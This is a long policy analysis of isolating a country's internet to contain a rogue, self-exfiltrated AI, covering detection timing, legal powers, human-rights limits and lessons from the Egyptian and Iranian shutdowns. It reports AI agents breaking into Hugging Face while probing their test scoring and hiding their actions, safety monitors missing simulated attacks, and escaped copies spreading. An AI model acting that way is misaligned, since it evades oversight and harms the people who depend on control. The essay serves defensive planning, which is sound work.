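Attribution could take longer still, since governments may dispute who or what is responsible, but the cut need not always wait for it. In 1988, engineers closed the mail bridges because they knew something was spreading, about 17 hours before researchers at MIT finished working out the worm's code. A government could act on the same basis against a conspicuous outbreak, but it would struggle to justify cutting the country off from the internet abroad over a few suspicious logins.

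Preparation would shorten authorisation and execution more than the other steps. A law could name the person who decides and a deputy for when that person is asleep, and gateway operators could keep tested instructions ready. If this cut the two steps from eight hours to one, the chance of keeping every copy out would rise from 60% to 66% with the one-day doubling time, and from almost nothing to 3% with the six-hour one. Larger gains would require faster detection and attribution, which depend heavily on what companies and foreign governments report. Early reports would be especially valuable during what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, the short period when an AI has escaped but still relies on a few computers that authorities can identify. Shutting down those computers might make a national cut unnecessary.

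### Should a machine make the decision?

The worm researchers thought only automatic defences could react quickly enough. Gruetzemacher partly agrees. For accidental incidents, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading or shut down a nuclear reactor. Against an AI that resists control, he generally wants officials to authorise each step, although he recognises that some incidents could move faster than people can decide. He considers automatic triggers poorly suited to the most drastic measures, such as shutting down the power supply, because of the damage a false alarm would cause.

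Most alarms would probably be false. A detector that checked the country's traffic once an hour and gave a false alarm in one check out of 10,000 would disconnect the country by mistake about once every 14 months, while a real outbreak might not come for decades. Each mistake would interrupt foreign payments, calls and cloud services, and after a few of them officials would be tempted to switch the detector off. Gruetzemacher also wants circuit-breakers to disconnect by default if someone compromises them. That is sensible against an AI that attacks the mechanism, but a faulty trigger could then cut the country off too. A hostile state that learned what the detector looks for could imitate it and get the country to disconnect itself.

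Automation would help most against something like Slammer, whose traffic was enormous and easy to recognise. An AI that moved slowly and used stolen passwords would be much harder to detect. A possible compromise is an automatic cut that expires after 30 minutes unless officials renew it. This would limit the harm from each false alarm, but officials would have only half an hour to decide whether to keep the country disconnected. In 1988, MILNET's mail bridges stayed open for several hours after its monitoring centre received the first warnings, and far less depended on that network.

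## Who can order a cut, and on what evidence

Officials who order a cut within hours will be acting on incomplete evidence. They have to judge whether an AI outside human control is really behind what they are seeing, since criminals could cause similar damage and a hostile state could fake the signs. They also have to judge whether the AI is still mostly abroad, and whether a smaller measure, such as disconnecting one data centre, would stop it. Roughly, a cut is worth making if

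$$p \times r \times H > C$$

where *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *r* the share of the harm that the cut would prevent, *H* the harm without a cut and *C* the cost of the cut.

Waiting raises *p* if the evidence keeps pointing the same way, but it lowers *r* because copies keep arriving. Take the country with 2% of the machines in the earlier example, and suppose that a cut helps only if it keeps every copy out. Officials put *p* at 10% after six hours and 50% after 24. If the copies double once a day, the harm would have to be 13 times the cost of the cut to justify it at six hours, but only three times the cost at 24 hours, so officials should probably wait. If the copies double every six hours, the harm would have to be 15 times the cost at six hours and about 50 times at 24, so better evidence would come too late to help. An estimate of how fast the AI is spreading is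 therefore nearly as valuable as proof that it exists.

The first evidence would probably come from an AI company. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But such monitors may be unreliable. When Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times, half were never caught and only eight were caught every time.

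OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue operating. This is reasonable for a company because it loses little by pausing some agents for an afternoon. A government that applied the same rule to its international internet connections would cut the country off whenever its analysts needed more than half an hour to reach a conclusion.

### What happened when officials rehearsed it

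*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on the closest thing to a rehearsal of this decision, a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. RAND ran it four times from spring 2025, each time with different players in the roles of the cabinet-level officials on the US National Security Council who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom played in the last run. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

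In the first half of the two-hour exercise, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players' advice depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
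- Against terrorists, they thought the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably with China in it.
- Against a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

A government cannot mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so the players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

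The second half of the game was set a week later. By then, investigators had attributed the attack to AI agents that were spreading through systems worldwide and taking over factories. All four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted international cooperation, including a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. Many doubted that any response could work once the agents had spread so far.

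Smith and colleagues record no proposal to cut the United States off from foreign networks, but this is weak evidence against the idea. The players were discussing options that the organisers had prepared, and the attack was already inside the country when the game began, so a border cut would have come too late. A cut would also have hindered the coordination with foreign governments and companies that the players considered vital.

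The week between the two halves is probably the most useful detail for a government considering isolation. Ten copies that double daily become 1,280 in a week, with about 26 of them in a country that has 2% of the machines. A border cut would therefore have to be among the steps officials take before they know who is responsible. It would help somewhat against any attacker operating from abroad, but would cost far more than anything on the players' list.

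### Where a network cut falls among the responses

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 is limited to a single facility, as when a developer stops its own agents. Companies already sell tools for this. Axios reports that one from Salesforce's MuleSoft can halt a single request, an agent or a company's entire account, and block the passwords and keys that an agent needs. Class 1 restricts networks, cloud computing regions and fleets of robots. Class 2 shuts down power and production, which would disrupt food, water and medical care for perhaps billions of people. He would reserve Class 2 for cases where humanity would otherwise imminently lose power over its future.

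Network segmentation is in Class 1, both as an automatic circuit-breaker for accidents and as a deliberate step against an AI that resists control. But for accidents, "cross-border infrastructure decoupling" is in Class 2, alongside shutdowns that several countries carry out together. One country cutting its own connections would most naturally be Class 1, and a coordinated closure of many borders would be Class 2.

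His rule for choosing a class is that the harm from the incident should be of about the same order as the harm from the response. This is the inequality above with *p* and *r* both set to 1. Officials who doubt that the threat is real, or that the cut would work, should require the harm from the incident to be correspondingly larger.

Telling an accident from an attack is harder. The Hugging Face breach had features of both, since the agents were mainly trying to find out how their tests were scored, but some disguised what they were doing. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and acknowledges that officials would need some way to recognise the difference. They probably won't have one in the first hours. It would make sense to keep any early cut short and easy to reverse, and to require a separate decision from someone more senior to extend it.

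### American law

The main American power over cables dates from 1942. Under section 706(d) of the Communications Act, the president can close "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. He can also put such a facility under the control of a government department, with compensation for its owner. A separate subsection covers radio and requires only a national emergency.

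This distinction works badly for a rogue AI. Cables carry nearly all of the country's foreign traffic and presumably come under the wire rule, so the president would have to call the AI a threat of war to close them. Satellite ground stations use radio, so he could close them in any emergency. A president who wanted to close the cables quickly would therefore have a legal reason to blame a foreign state. RAND's exercise suggests this could be dangerous, because players who blamed China recommended preparing for a confrontation with it.

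The section binds anyone who operates such facilities within American jurisdiction. The usual maximum penalty for refusing is a $1,000 fine or a year in prison for an individual, and a $5,000 fine for a company. The fine would do little to deter a telecommunications company, though the prison term might deter its executives. The president has delegated the execution of these powers to the director of the White House science office but must still issue the proclamation himself.

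It is also unclear whether the president could order anything milder than closure. In a report from the U.S. Senate (2010), the homeland security committee accepted that he could shut down a network under section 706, but was not sure he could order companies to block one piece of malicious code or tell a power company to protect itself. The same doubt may apply to discarding foreign packets while domestic traffic continues, since that is also milder than closure. Closing the stations where submarine cables come ashore might avoid this problem, as long as they carry no domestic traffic.

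The committee's doubts came partly from Cyber ShockWave, a February 2010 exercise that simulated a cyberattack. Former deputy attorney general Jamie Gorelick, who played the attorney general, said several times that no settled law determined what the president could tell private companies to do. In 2025, players in RAND's exercise were still asking whether the government could carry out a coordinated shutdown at all.

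The committee responded with S. 3480, which became known as the "kill switch" bill. It would have let the president order emergency measures against an actual or imminent cyberattack on the most critical infrastructure without proclaiming a threat of war, so it would have suited a rogue AI better than section 706 does. The measures had to be the least disruptive that would work. They would have expired after 30 days unless the president extended them, and after 120 days unless Congress agreed. The bill covered only particular systems whose loss would cause a catastrophe, judged by factors such as more than 2,500 immediate deaths or $25 billion of damage in the first year. The president probably could not have used it to close the whole border.

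The bill's sponsors replied to the nickname in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010). They argued that the president already had nearly unchecked power under section 706 and would be less likely to use it if he had a more precise power. CCIA, a technology industry association, objected that the bill would leave section 706 unchanged. This was a good objection, because a president who found the new limits inconvenient could still have used section 706.

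TV Technology's *Cybersecurity senators say they wouldn't give U.S. president authority to kill Internet* reports that the bill expired with that Congress. Egypt's government cut off the country's internet weeks later. According to Bloomberg (2011), the Egyptian shutdown turned some businesses and consumer groups against giving the president such a power. The sponsors then introduced a version that denied every federal official "the authority to shut down the Internet" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Lieberman, Collins, Carper Introduce Bill to Address Serious Cyber Security Threats*), but it did not become law either.

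### Other countries and international law

Other governments have powers that would be easier to use against an AI, because they don't depend on war.

| Power | Who decides | When | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 706(d), wire | President | State or threat of war | Ends six months after the war or threat, or earlier if Congress resolves |
| US, section 706(c), radio | President | War, disaster or other national emergency | No fixed end |
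| UK, Communications Act 2003, section 132 | Secretary of state, through the regulator Ofcom | Threat to public safety, public health or national security | No fixed end; providers can object afterwards |
| UK, Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | The King in Council, or a senior minister if that would take too long | Emergency threatening serious damage, where existing law is inadequate | Parliament must approve within seven days of receiving the regulations; they lapse after 30 days |
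| China, Cybersecurity Law | State Council | National security, public order and major security incidents | Temporary, in specified areas; no fixed end |
| India, telecom suspension rules of 2024 | Home secretary of the union or a state | Public emergency or public safety | 15 days per order; published reasons; review within five days |

Britain's section 132 works provider by provider, so a national cut would take many separate directions. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act could cover every provider at once, but an unprepared government might lose hours drafting them. China's law refers to restrictions in specified areas, wording that does not easily fit closing the whole border. This would matter little in practice, because state-owned carriers run the country's main gateways. (The amendments that took effect in January 2026 mostly concerned penalties and the support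 and supervision of AI.) Russia's law goes further than any of these, since it lets the regulator take over traffic management directly.

Other countries could copy India's rule for urgent cases. When the home secretary cannot act in time, an authorised official of at least joint secretary rank can order a suspension, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours.

International telecommunications law would do little to stop a state from ordering a cut. Article 34 of the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lets a member state cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security. Article 35 lets it suspend international service altogether, including traffic that only passes through the country. The state must immediately notify the other members through the ITU's secretary-general,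 but it does not need approval or have to give reasons. Other governments might reasonably want an explanation, because understanding the threat could help them protect their own networks.

### The human-rights tests

Human-rights law is more demanding. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers", and a border cut interrupts that exchange. A government may restrict this freedom only by law, and only when the restriction is necessary for a legitimate aim, such as national security, and proportionate to it. Britain, India and the United States have ratified the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it.

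For the first test, the UN Human Rights Committee requires a law that is precise enough for people to know what it permits and that doesn't give officials unlimited discretion. Stretching "threat of war" to cover software that belongs to no state would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. A statute that described the AI emergency in advance would meet it better.

Whether a cut is necessary depends on where the AI is. If all the copies are abroad, governments have a strong case, because a cut could plausibly protect people's lives. If copies are already spreading inside the country, officials would have to show that closing the border would still help, for example by cutting the copies off from instructions. The committee also expects a government to show a direct and immediate connection between what it restricts and the threat, so a general fear of AI would not be enough.

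Proportionality means choosing the least intrusive measure that works. A government would have to explain why it could not disconnect one laboratory or filter certain traffic instead. Keeping domestic services running would count in its favour. An allow-list for hospitals and payment systems would be easy to defend, while one that kept officials and friendly journalists online, as Iran's did, would not. A cut that was proportionate for six hours while analysts examined the evidence may no longer be proportionate after six weeks.

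Article 4 lets a state suspend some rights, including this one, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state must officially proclaim the emergency, do no more than the situation strictly requires, and inform the other parties through the UN secretary-general. An AI taking over power and water systems could qualify as such an emergency, but a few hundred stolen passwords would not.

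### The power could be turned on dissent

The main objection to giving governments this power for an AI emergency is that they would use it against their own people. Past shutdowns support the objection, since the national cuts in Egypt, Libya and Iran had nothing to do with AI. An AI threat might also be an unusually good pretext. Most of the evidence would be in the logs of companies and intelligence agencies, and a government could refuse to publish it on the grounds that the AI would read it too. Journalists and opposition politicians could not then check whether the threat existed.

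Frederick Joyce, a telecommunications lawyer, argues in JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) that a president could abuse the power without ordering a cut, by threatening to close mobile companies unless they stopped carrying reports he disliked. He points out that the Communications Act does not define war or national emergency in a way that would restrain anyone. Joyce also claims that no president has invoked section 706. That seems wrong, because the notes in the U.S. Code list an order of December 10, 1941, on the control of radio stations and priority for communications. But it was a wartime order, which President Truman revoked in 1947, and it does not affect Joyce's main point.

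*The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary by the Office of Rep. Eshoo of a bill to restrict section 706, describes the most detailed safeguards. Under the bill, the president could act only against an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, and only by the least restrictive means. He would have to notify congressional leaders, senior officials and the communications regulator within 12 hours. The order would lapse 48 hours after that notice unless three-fifths of each chamber approved it, including at least a quarter of the minority party. The government would also have to compensate providers and their customers.

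None of these conditions would delay the cut, and speed matters most against a fast-spreading AI. The president could keep the country disconnected for up to 60 hours before Congress had to agree, which would give analysts time to learn much more about the threat. The weak point is that Congress would have to meet and vote during a cyberattack. The bill helps by letting congressional leaders extend the deadline by consensus, but they would need a way to reach each other without the network.

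India's experience suggests that procedural rules alone do not prevent the misuse of shutdowns. In 2020 its Supreme Court ruled that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders so that people could challenge them in court. Authorities still ordered dozens of shutdowns a year afterward, and several states have cut mobile internet to stop cheating in exams. Limiting an AI shutdown power to international connections would not prevent misuse either, because protesters depend on foreign platforms and a government that wants to hide a crackdown has a strong motive to cut the country off from the outside world. A stronger safeguard would be to give technical experts outside the government immediate access to the evidence, and to end the cut automatically if they do not confirm the threat within a day or two.

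## Cutting the routes to foreign networks

Once officials order a cut, staff at the networks on the border have to carry it out. They can withdraw the routes to the country, discard packets at the gateway, interfere with the DNS, or physically disconnect cables and equipment. A government facing protests has largely succeeded once most people are offline. Containing an AI is harder because one remaining connection is enough to carry a copy of it or its instructions.

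| Method | Speed | Completeness | Reversal | Possible exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route withdrawal | Minutes for each network | Stops packets coming in, but not necessarily those going out | Under half an hour in Egypt | Whole blocks of addresses |
| Packet discard | Minutes to about two hours | Nearly total in both directions, but only at gateways that take part | Potentially minutes | Single users, addresses or services |
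| DNS interference | Immediate for new lookups, up to two days for stored answers | Poor, since numerical addresses still work | Up to two days | Single names |
| Physical disconnection | Minutes at a staffed site, much longer across many sites | Total for each link | Minutes for an unplugged fibre, days or weeks for a severed one | Whole links |

### Withdrawing the routes

Egypt's government cut the country off from the internet on the night of January 27, 2011, as protests against President Hosni Mubarak grew. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) reconstructs the shutdown. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, about 2,500 of Egypt's 2,928 visible address blocks disappeared from the world's routing tables within 20 minutes of 22:12 GMT. By 23:30 only 176 were left.

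Egypt does not seem to have had a single switch. Scientific American reported that five providers shut down one after another, about three minutes apart on average. Jim Cowie of Renesys, a company that monitored internet routing, thought this meant each had received a phone call. When Egypt reconnected, the first routes reappeared at 9:29 a.m. on February 2, and more than 2,500 were back 27 minutes later, according to Lantern.

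The government also made exceptions. Noor, a provider with 4.9% of the country's connected addresses, stayed online for four days, apparently because it served the stock exchange. Lantern counts 83 address blocks, including those of the exchange and two national banks, that remained reachable until the evening of January 31 and then disappeared together. Cowie later wrote that the government had needed several days to find the last connections, but the simultaneous disappearance fits better with a deliberate exception that officials then revoked.

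Egypt's experience suggests that a country can withdraw routes and still keep some organisations online. Most networks ignore announcements for blocks smaller than 256 addresses, so a bank with its own block of at least that size can stay connected, but an official using an ordinary home connection cannot stay online without the rest of the block. Analysts often describe withdrawal as all or nothing. For example, Filterwatch's *IRAN* (2026), a joint report by several groups that monitor Iran's internet, argues that if Iran had withdrawn its main routes, it could no longer have granted access to approved people and organisations.

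A more serious weakness for containment is that withdrawal stops packets from coming in but does not by itself stop them from going out. Lantern notes that some Egyptian computers infected with the Conficker worm kept sending packets abroad after their routes had gone, because nobody was filtering outgoing traffic. Replies could not get back, so ordinary browsing was impossible. But Slammer needed no reply to infect a machine, and an AI could send out stolen passwords or instructions without waiting for an answer. Withdrawal alone would therefore protect a country from copies of the AI abroad better than it would protect other countries from copies inside it.

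### Discarding packets at the gateway

Discarding packets at the gateway can block traffic in both directions if the rule covers outgoing as well as incoming packets. The operator can restore traffic by removing the rule, and can add exceptions for users or services on an allow-list.

The method works only on routers where somebody has installed the rule, so a link that bypasses them stays open. An AI that gained control of a gateway router could also remove the rule without changing the public routing tables.

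### Iran on January 8, 2026

Iran's first shutdown of 2026 is the best-documented example of this method. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) uses traffic data from the network-monitoring company Kentik, and *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) uses data from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites. Iran's state gateway company, TIC, treated the internet's older numerical addresses (IPv4) differently from the newer ones (IPv6).

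| UTC | Tehran | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11:42 | 3:12 p.m. | TIC began withdrawing IPv6 routes |
| 11:50 | 3:20 p.m. | The IPv6 address space that Iranian networks announced fell by 98.5% |
| Just before 13:30 | About 5 p.m. | Most of the remaining IPv6 traffic stopped |
| 16:30 | 8 p.m. | Total traffic began to fall |
| 17:00 | 8:30 p.m. | Traffic was down by nearly 90% |
| 18:45 | 10:15 p.m. | Traffic was effectively zero |
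| 19:00 | 10:30 p.m. | TIC dropped some of its foreign providers and all the networks with which it exchanged traffic for free |

(Madory's article gives 7 p.m. as the local time when traffic began to fall. His notice from the same night, *Iran Goes Dark as Government Cuts Itself Off from Internet*, has 8 p.m., which fits Iran's time zone.)

Few Iranians would have noticed the first step, the withdrawal of IPv6 routes. Madory found that IPv6 normally made up less than 1% of the data entering Iran. Belson found that it made up about 12% of traffic generated by people, but the two figures probably differ because they were counted differently. The withdrawal was less complete than the table suggests, since Filterwatch found that many of the IPv6 routes remained in a small number of networks for another five hours.

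The main cut discarded IPv4 packets but left nearly all the routes in place. Madory thinks TIC kept the routes so it could reconnect selected users. He contrasts this with IPv6, where withdrawing the routes left nobody connected.

Most of the traffic stopped in the first half hour, but the last tenth took another 105 minutes. For containment, the relevant figure is the time until all traffic stops. It is unclear why this took so long, though TIC may have dealt with domestic operators one at a time or started with the largest. The first visible step also came almost five hours before the main cut. Routing tables are public, so an AI monitoring them would have had time to send copies or instructions into the country. A government trying to shut out an AI should cut off both kinds of address at once.

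At 19:00 TIC disconnected from Russia's state-owned Rostelecom, Gulf Bridge International and other foreign providers. Its IPv4 routes stayed up through its remaining foreign providers. Traffic had already stopped, so this probably made little immediate difference, but it left fewer links on which a mistake could let packets through.

Iran had years of practice and only two gateways to manage, but it still seems to have made mistakes. According to *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by the Georgia Tech outage-monitoring project IODA, Project Ainita thought the cut looked rushed because it also took down the domestic network and the SIM cards of privileged users. Then on January 9, less than a day into the cut, several universities came back online for about three and a half hours. They used the gateway run by the research institute IPM, which has its own technically independent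 international connection. Belson could not tell whether this was intentional. At the home connection speed described earlier, three and a half hours is long enough to download a 15-gigabyte model ten times.

### How Iran moved from withdrawal to discard

In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, Iran used both methods. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the share of Iran's allocated IPv4 blocks visible in routing tables fell from 85.1% to 62.3% on November 20 and to 54.7% the next day. About 440 blocks had disappeared. By November 25, the share had risen to 79.9%.

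IODA calls withdrawing routes the main method of the 2019 shutdown, but these figures suggest that discarding traffic caused much of the outage. Iranians lost nearly all access on the evening of November 16, but the routing tables still looked normal on November 17. Even at the lowest point, almost two-thirds of the usual address blocks were still visible. The figures better fit Madory's description that Iran withdrew some networks' routes and blocked the traffic of others. IODA also found that individual providers disconnected at very different times. A government trying to cut foreign connections before an AI arrived would want to avoid this.

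Iran's 2022 shutdowns were much narrower. After Mahsa (Jhina) Amini died in custody, the government shut down the three main mobile networks from 4 p.m. until around midnight on 13 consecutive days, a total of about 100 hours. Fixed lines stayed on, and their traffic rose as some people switched to them. A cut like this would do almost nothing to contain an AI, because servers and data centres use fixed lines.

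The first nationwide shutdown that clearly left routing alone was in June 2025, during a 12-day war with Israel. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the change of method to 2022, because nearly all the usual address blocks stayed visible then, as in 2026. But they took their 2022 snapshots at about 3:30 in the morning, after each night's curfew had ended, and IODA saw routes disappear during the curfews.

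In that shutdown, Iran combined false DNS answers, a list of permitted protocols and inspection of packet contents. The government said it was defending against cyberattacks, so this is the Iranian shutdown whose stated purpose comes closest to that of a cut against an AI. International traffic fell by about 90% according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, while Filterwatch puts the largest drop at 97%. Millions of people still reached the outside world with circumvention tools, which an AI able to break into computers could presumably have used too. The January 2026 shutdown went much further, and Cloudflare measured less than 0.01% of peak traffic the day after the cut.

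Sources date the wartime cut of 2026 from either February 28 or March 1, apparently because the cut was only partial on the first day. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that an internet-wide scan lost contact with about four times as many Iranian addresses as usual on February 28. By March 1 it had lost 99% of the addresses on its list, so they date the full shutdown from then.

Iran moved to discarding packets mainly because this method allows exceptions, which make a long shutdown cheaper for the government. But a rogue AI could also get in through these exceptions. A government trying to contain one might do better to combine the two methods, withdrawing the routes of networks that need no foreign contact and discarding packets for the rest.

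### Interfering with the DNS

A government can order domestic internet providers to give false answers, or none, when customers look up foreign domain names. Iran's filters already do this for banned sites. They intercept the lookup and return a domestic address that leads to a notice. The order takes effect immediately for new lookups, but computers that already have the correct answer can keep using it. Rothenberger and colleagues found that security records at the top of the DNS were valid for 24 to 48 hours.

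Whether DNS interference would hinder an AI depends on how it finds other machines. In Palisade Research's replication test, each copy found its next target under a fixed name, so DNS interference could have stopped the copies from spreading further. But an AI could instead give each copy a list of numerical addresses. If the gateway already discards foreign packets, false DNS answers add almost nothing. They are more useful when the border stays partly open, because they make people less likely to connect by accident to a site the AI controls.

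### Disconnecting the equipment

Cutting power to a router or unplugging a fibre stops all traffic on that link, however the software is configured. This is the main advantage of physical disconnection against an AI that has broken into an operator's network, because the AI could undo a rule or announce a route again but could not plug a cable back in.

The disadvantage is that someone has to be at every site. Severing a cable would save little time, and repairs could take weeks, so it makes more sense to switch off the equipment where the cable comes ashore. Disconnecting a single link also achieves little if others remain. *Internet Infrastructure* (Cowie, 2013) describes how an Iranian operator lost its connection through Turkey in October 2012. Some machines stopped responding on the Turkish paths for several hours, but traffic moved to other links and the country's routing showed no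 lasting effect.

The methods work best together. Gateway staff could discard packets first, because that is fast and easy to reverse, and then end the routing sessions with foreign neighbours. Iran did both on January 8, in roughly that order. While gateway staff do this, technicians could travel to the sites and unplug the links that nobody on the allow-list needs. Unplugging links would be worth the trouble if the government expected the cut to last more than a day or suspected that the AI had reached the routers.

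### How many networks have to obey

All of this assumes that the government knows which networks connect the country to the outside world, and that it can reach them. In 2012 Cowie counted, for each country, the domestic providers with a direct connection to a foreign one that was visible in the routing tables. He suggested thinking of the total as roughly the number of phone calls it would take to disconnect the country. His article, republished as Gizmodo's *Could an Internet Blackout Happen In Your Country?*, divides countries into four groups:

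- 61 countries, including Syria and Libya, had one or two such providers. Disconnecting them would be almost trivial.
- 72 countries, including Iran and Egypt, had fewer than ten. Disconnection would not be very difficult.
- 58 countries, including China, India and Mexico, had between ten and about 40. A determined government might manage it over days or weeks, but would struggle to keep the country offline.
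- About 32 countries, including the United States, Canada and the Netherlands, had more than 40. Cowie thought a rapid national shutdown there was implausible.

His 2013 update put Russia, Britain, Brazil and Japan in the last group. Germany almost certainly belongs there too, though it is not among his examples, because it has a competitive market and one of the world's largest exchange points in Frankfurt.

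Cowie also found that 17 countries had lost at least 90% of their connections since January 2012. Twelve had one or two providers, three had somewhat more, and two, Bangladesh and Lebanon, had 10 to 39. None had 40 or more. This is good evidence that well-connected countries withstand accidents, but weaker evidence that they would withstand a shutdown order from their own government, because no government of a country with 40 or more providers is known to have tried to impose one.

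Bangladesh and Lebanon also show how the count can mislead. Both lost service because of problems with submarine cables that many of their providers depended on. A government in such a country could disconnect it by contacting the cable's operator rather than the providers. Cuba, by contrast, gained two undersea links in 2013, but a single company still controlled everything that crossed the border, so the country was no harder to disconnect.

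*Mapping Local Internet Control*, a 2011 paper by Roberts, Larochelle and colleagues, instead counted each country's "points of control". Quartz's *How do internet censorship and surveillance actually work* describes these as the smallest set of networks that together account for at least 90% of a country's addresses. Iran and Libya had one each, and Egypt had three. China also had three, for about 240 million addresses. According to Lantern, having so few enabled China to cut off nearly all internet access in the Xinjiang region for ten months from July 2009. Lantern also reports that Russia had 2,346 autonomous systems, compared with China's 177.

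The two measures rank China differently because they measure different things. Three orders might silence 90% of a country's addresses, which is enough for censorship, but an AI could use the remaining 10%. Cowie's count of every operator at the border is therefore the better guide for containment. Even his count is probably too low, because it includes only connections visible in routing tables and would miss many private company networks and satellite dishes. CAIDA also notes that the census considers only a government forcing its own operators to disconnect, and that assessing other threats would require maps of cables, exchange points and buildings. The figures are also more than a decade old.

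A simple calculation shows why the number matters so much. If each of *n* operators closes all its foreign links correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of a complete cut is

$$P = q^n$$

If *q* is 99%, the cut is complete 98% of the time with two gateways. This falls to 67% with 40 operators and to 11% with 218, the number Cowie found at Brazil's border in early 2013. If *q* is only 95%, the chance with 40 operators is 13%. Real operators are not independent, and a regulator could check their work and call again, so a government that has time would have better odds than these. But calling 40 operators at Egypt's pace of one provider every three minutes would take two hours, and calling 218 would take 11. A message to all of them at once would be faster if they had agreed on it beforehand and each had staff on duty to act on it.

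Russia has tried to get around the problem with a law that lets its regulator take over traffic management from the operators. Germany and the United States would need something else, such as a register of every cross-border link with a tested instruction for each. Isolation is also harder for them because both have long land borders that fibre can cross, and Germany has nine neighbours. Returning to a state monopoly would make isolation easier but would make connections less reliable in ordinary years. After Costa Rica ended its telecoms monopoly, the number of networks at its border rose from 6 in January 2011 to 19 two years later. By Cowie's measure, that made the country much less likely to lose its connection by accident, but also harder to isolate on purpose.

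### Shutting down the whole internet

Vermeer sets out what would have to be true for each of the three ways of shutting down the global internet to work, and most of these conditions look doubtful.

To withdraw the backbone networks' routes, the American government would have to control nearly all of those networks at once and get them to act quickly, and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. Other networks' monitoring systems would probably detect such a large change and might automatically reverse or filter it. Backbone operators could make the outage worse by ignoring their neighbours' withdrawals, as happened by accident in a major 2020 outage. Vermeer most doubts the assumption that the AI could not set up fast routes of its own through smaller networks.

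The three DNS root server operators outside the United States are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. The bigger obstacle to containing an AI through the DNS is that a capable one may be able to connect to IP addresses without looking up domain names.

Physical disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of submarine cables would probably disrupt most traffic. According to one 2016 estimate, 50 to 70% of all internet traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Slowing the AI this way might help, but it would not cut the AI off. People would also have to organise the AI's removal without the internet.

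The hostile kill switch that Rothenberger and colleagues studied would exploit the newer systems that secure internet routing. These systems let networks check cryptographically who is entitled to announce an address block, and five regional registries sit near the top of the certificate hierarchy. An attacker who controlled a registry's keys could revoke a country's certificates, and every network that enforced the checks would then reject the country's routes. Recovery could take up to 48 hours, or longer if the attacker hit the DNS keys at the same time, because repairing each system might depend on the other.

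This method would be a poor way for other governments to quarantine a country where a rogue AI was running, although they could use it in principle. Rothenberger and colleagues assumed that every network used the secure protocols, but in 2017 only about 6% of announced IPv4 blocks had the necessary records. Vermeer cites a small 2022 survey in which only 15% of participants had reviewed or tested the newer routing protocol. The country could also still send packets out, as Egypt could. The greater concern is that an AI or a hostile state could steal the keys and use them to disconnect a country that wanted to stay online, or to keep one offline after its government had decided to reconnect.

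### What changes when the aim is one country

A government isolating only its own country avoids the biggest obstacle Vermeer identifies, because it needs to control only the networks on its own territory. New routes that an AI abroad finds through smaller foreign networks don't matter unless they cross the border. Foreign operators cannot undo the cut by filtering out the routing change or restoring old routes, because the country's own routers discard the packets. The DNS hardly matters for national isolation. Physical disconnection becomes realistic for an island with a few cables, though much less so for Germany.

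The drawback of a national cut is that it has to be complete. If it misses one fast link, it may barely slow a determined AI, whereas Vermeer's partial shutdown would still slow an AI everywhere. Finding every link takes a long time, so somebody has to do it before the emergency.

The government would also have to decide what to do about traffic that only passes through the country. When the Iranian operator lost its Turkish connection in 2012, an Iraqi network that depended on it lost that path too. If Germany shut off its border completely, many networks in neighbouring countries would have to find other routes all at once, possibly while also trying to contain the AI. German operators could avoid this by discarding only packets that start or end in Germany and forwarding the rest. The forwarded packets might include the AI's traffic, and the routers carrying them would still be reachable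 from abroad unless the operators protected those routers separately.

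## Filtering cross-border traffic instead of stopping it

Filtering cross-border traffic instead of stopping it would preserve most foreign payments, calls and cloud services. China has done this for more than 20 years, but its censors mostly know which websites they want to block. A government facing a rogue AI might not know what to block.

### How the Great Firewall works

The Great Firewall is a collection of devices on the networks that connect China to the rest of the world. These devices inspect traffic entering or leaving the country but not domestic traffic (Wu, Zohaib and colleagues, 2025, *A Wall Behind A Wall*).

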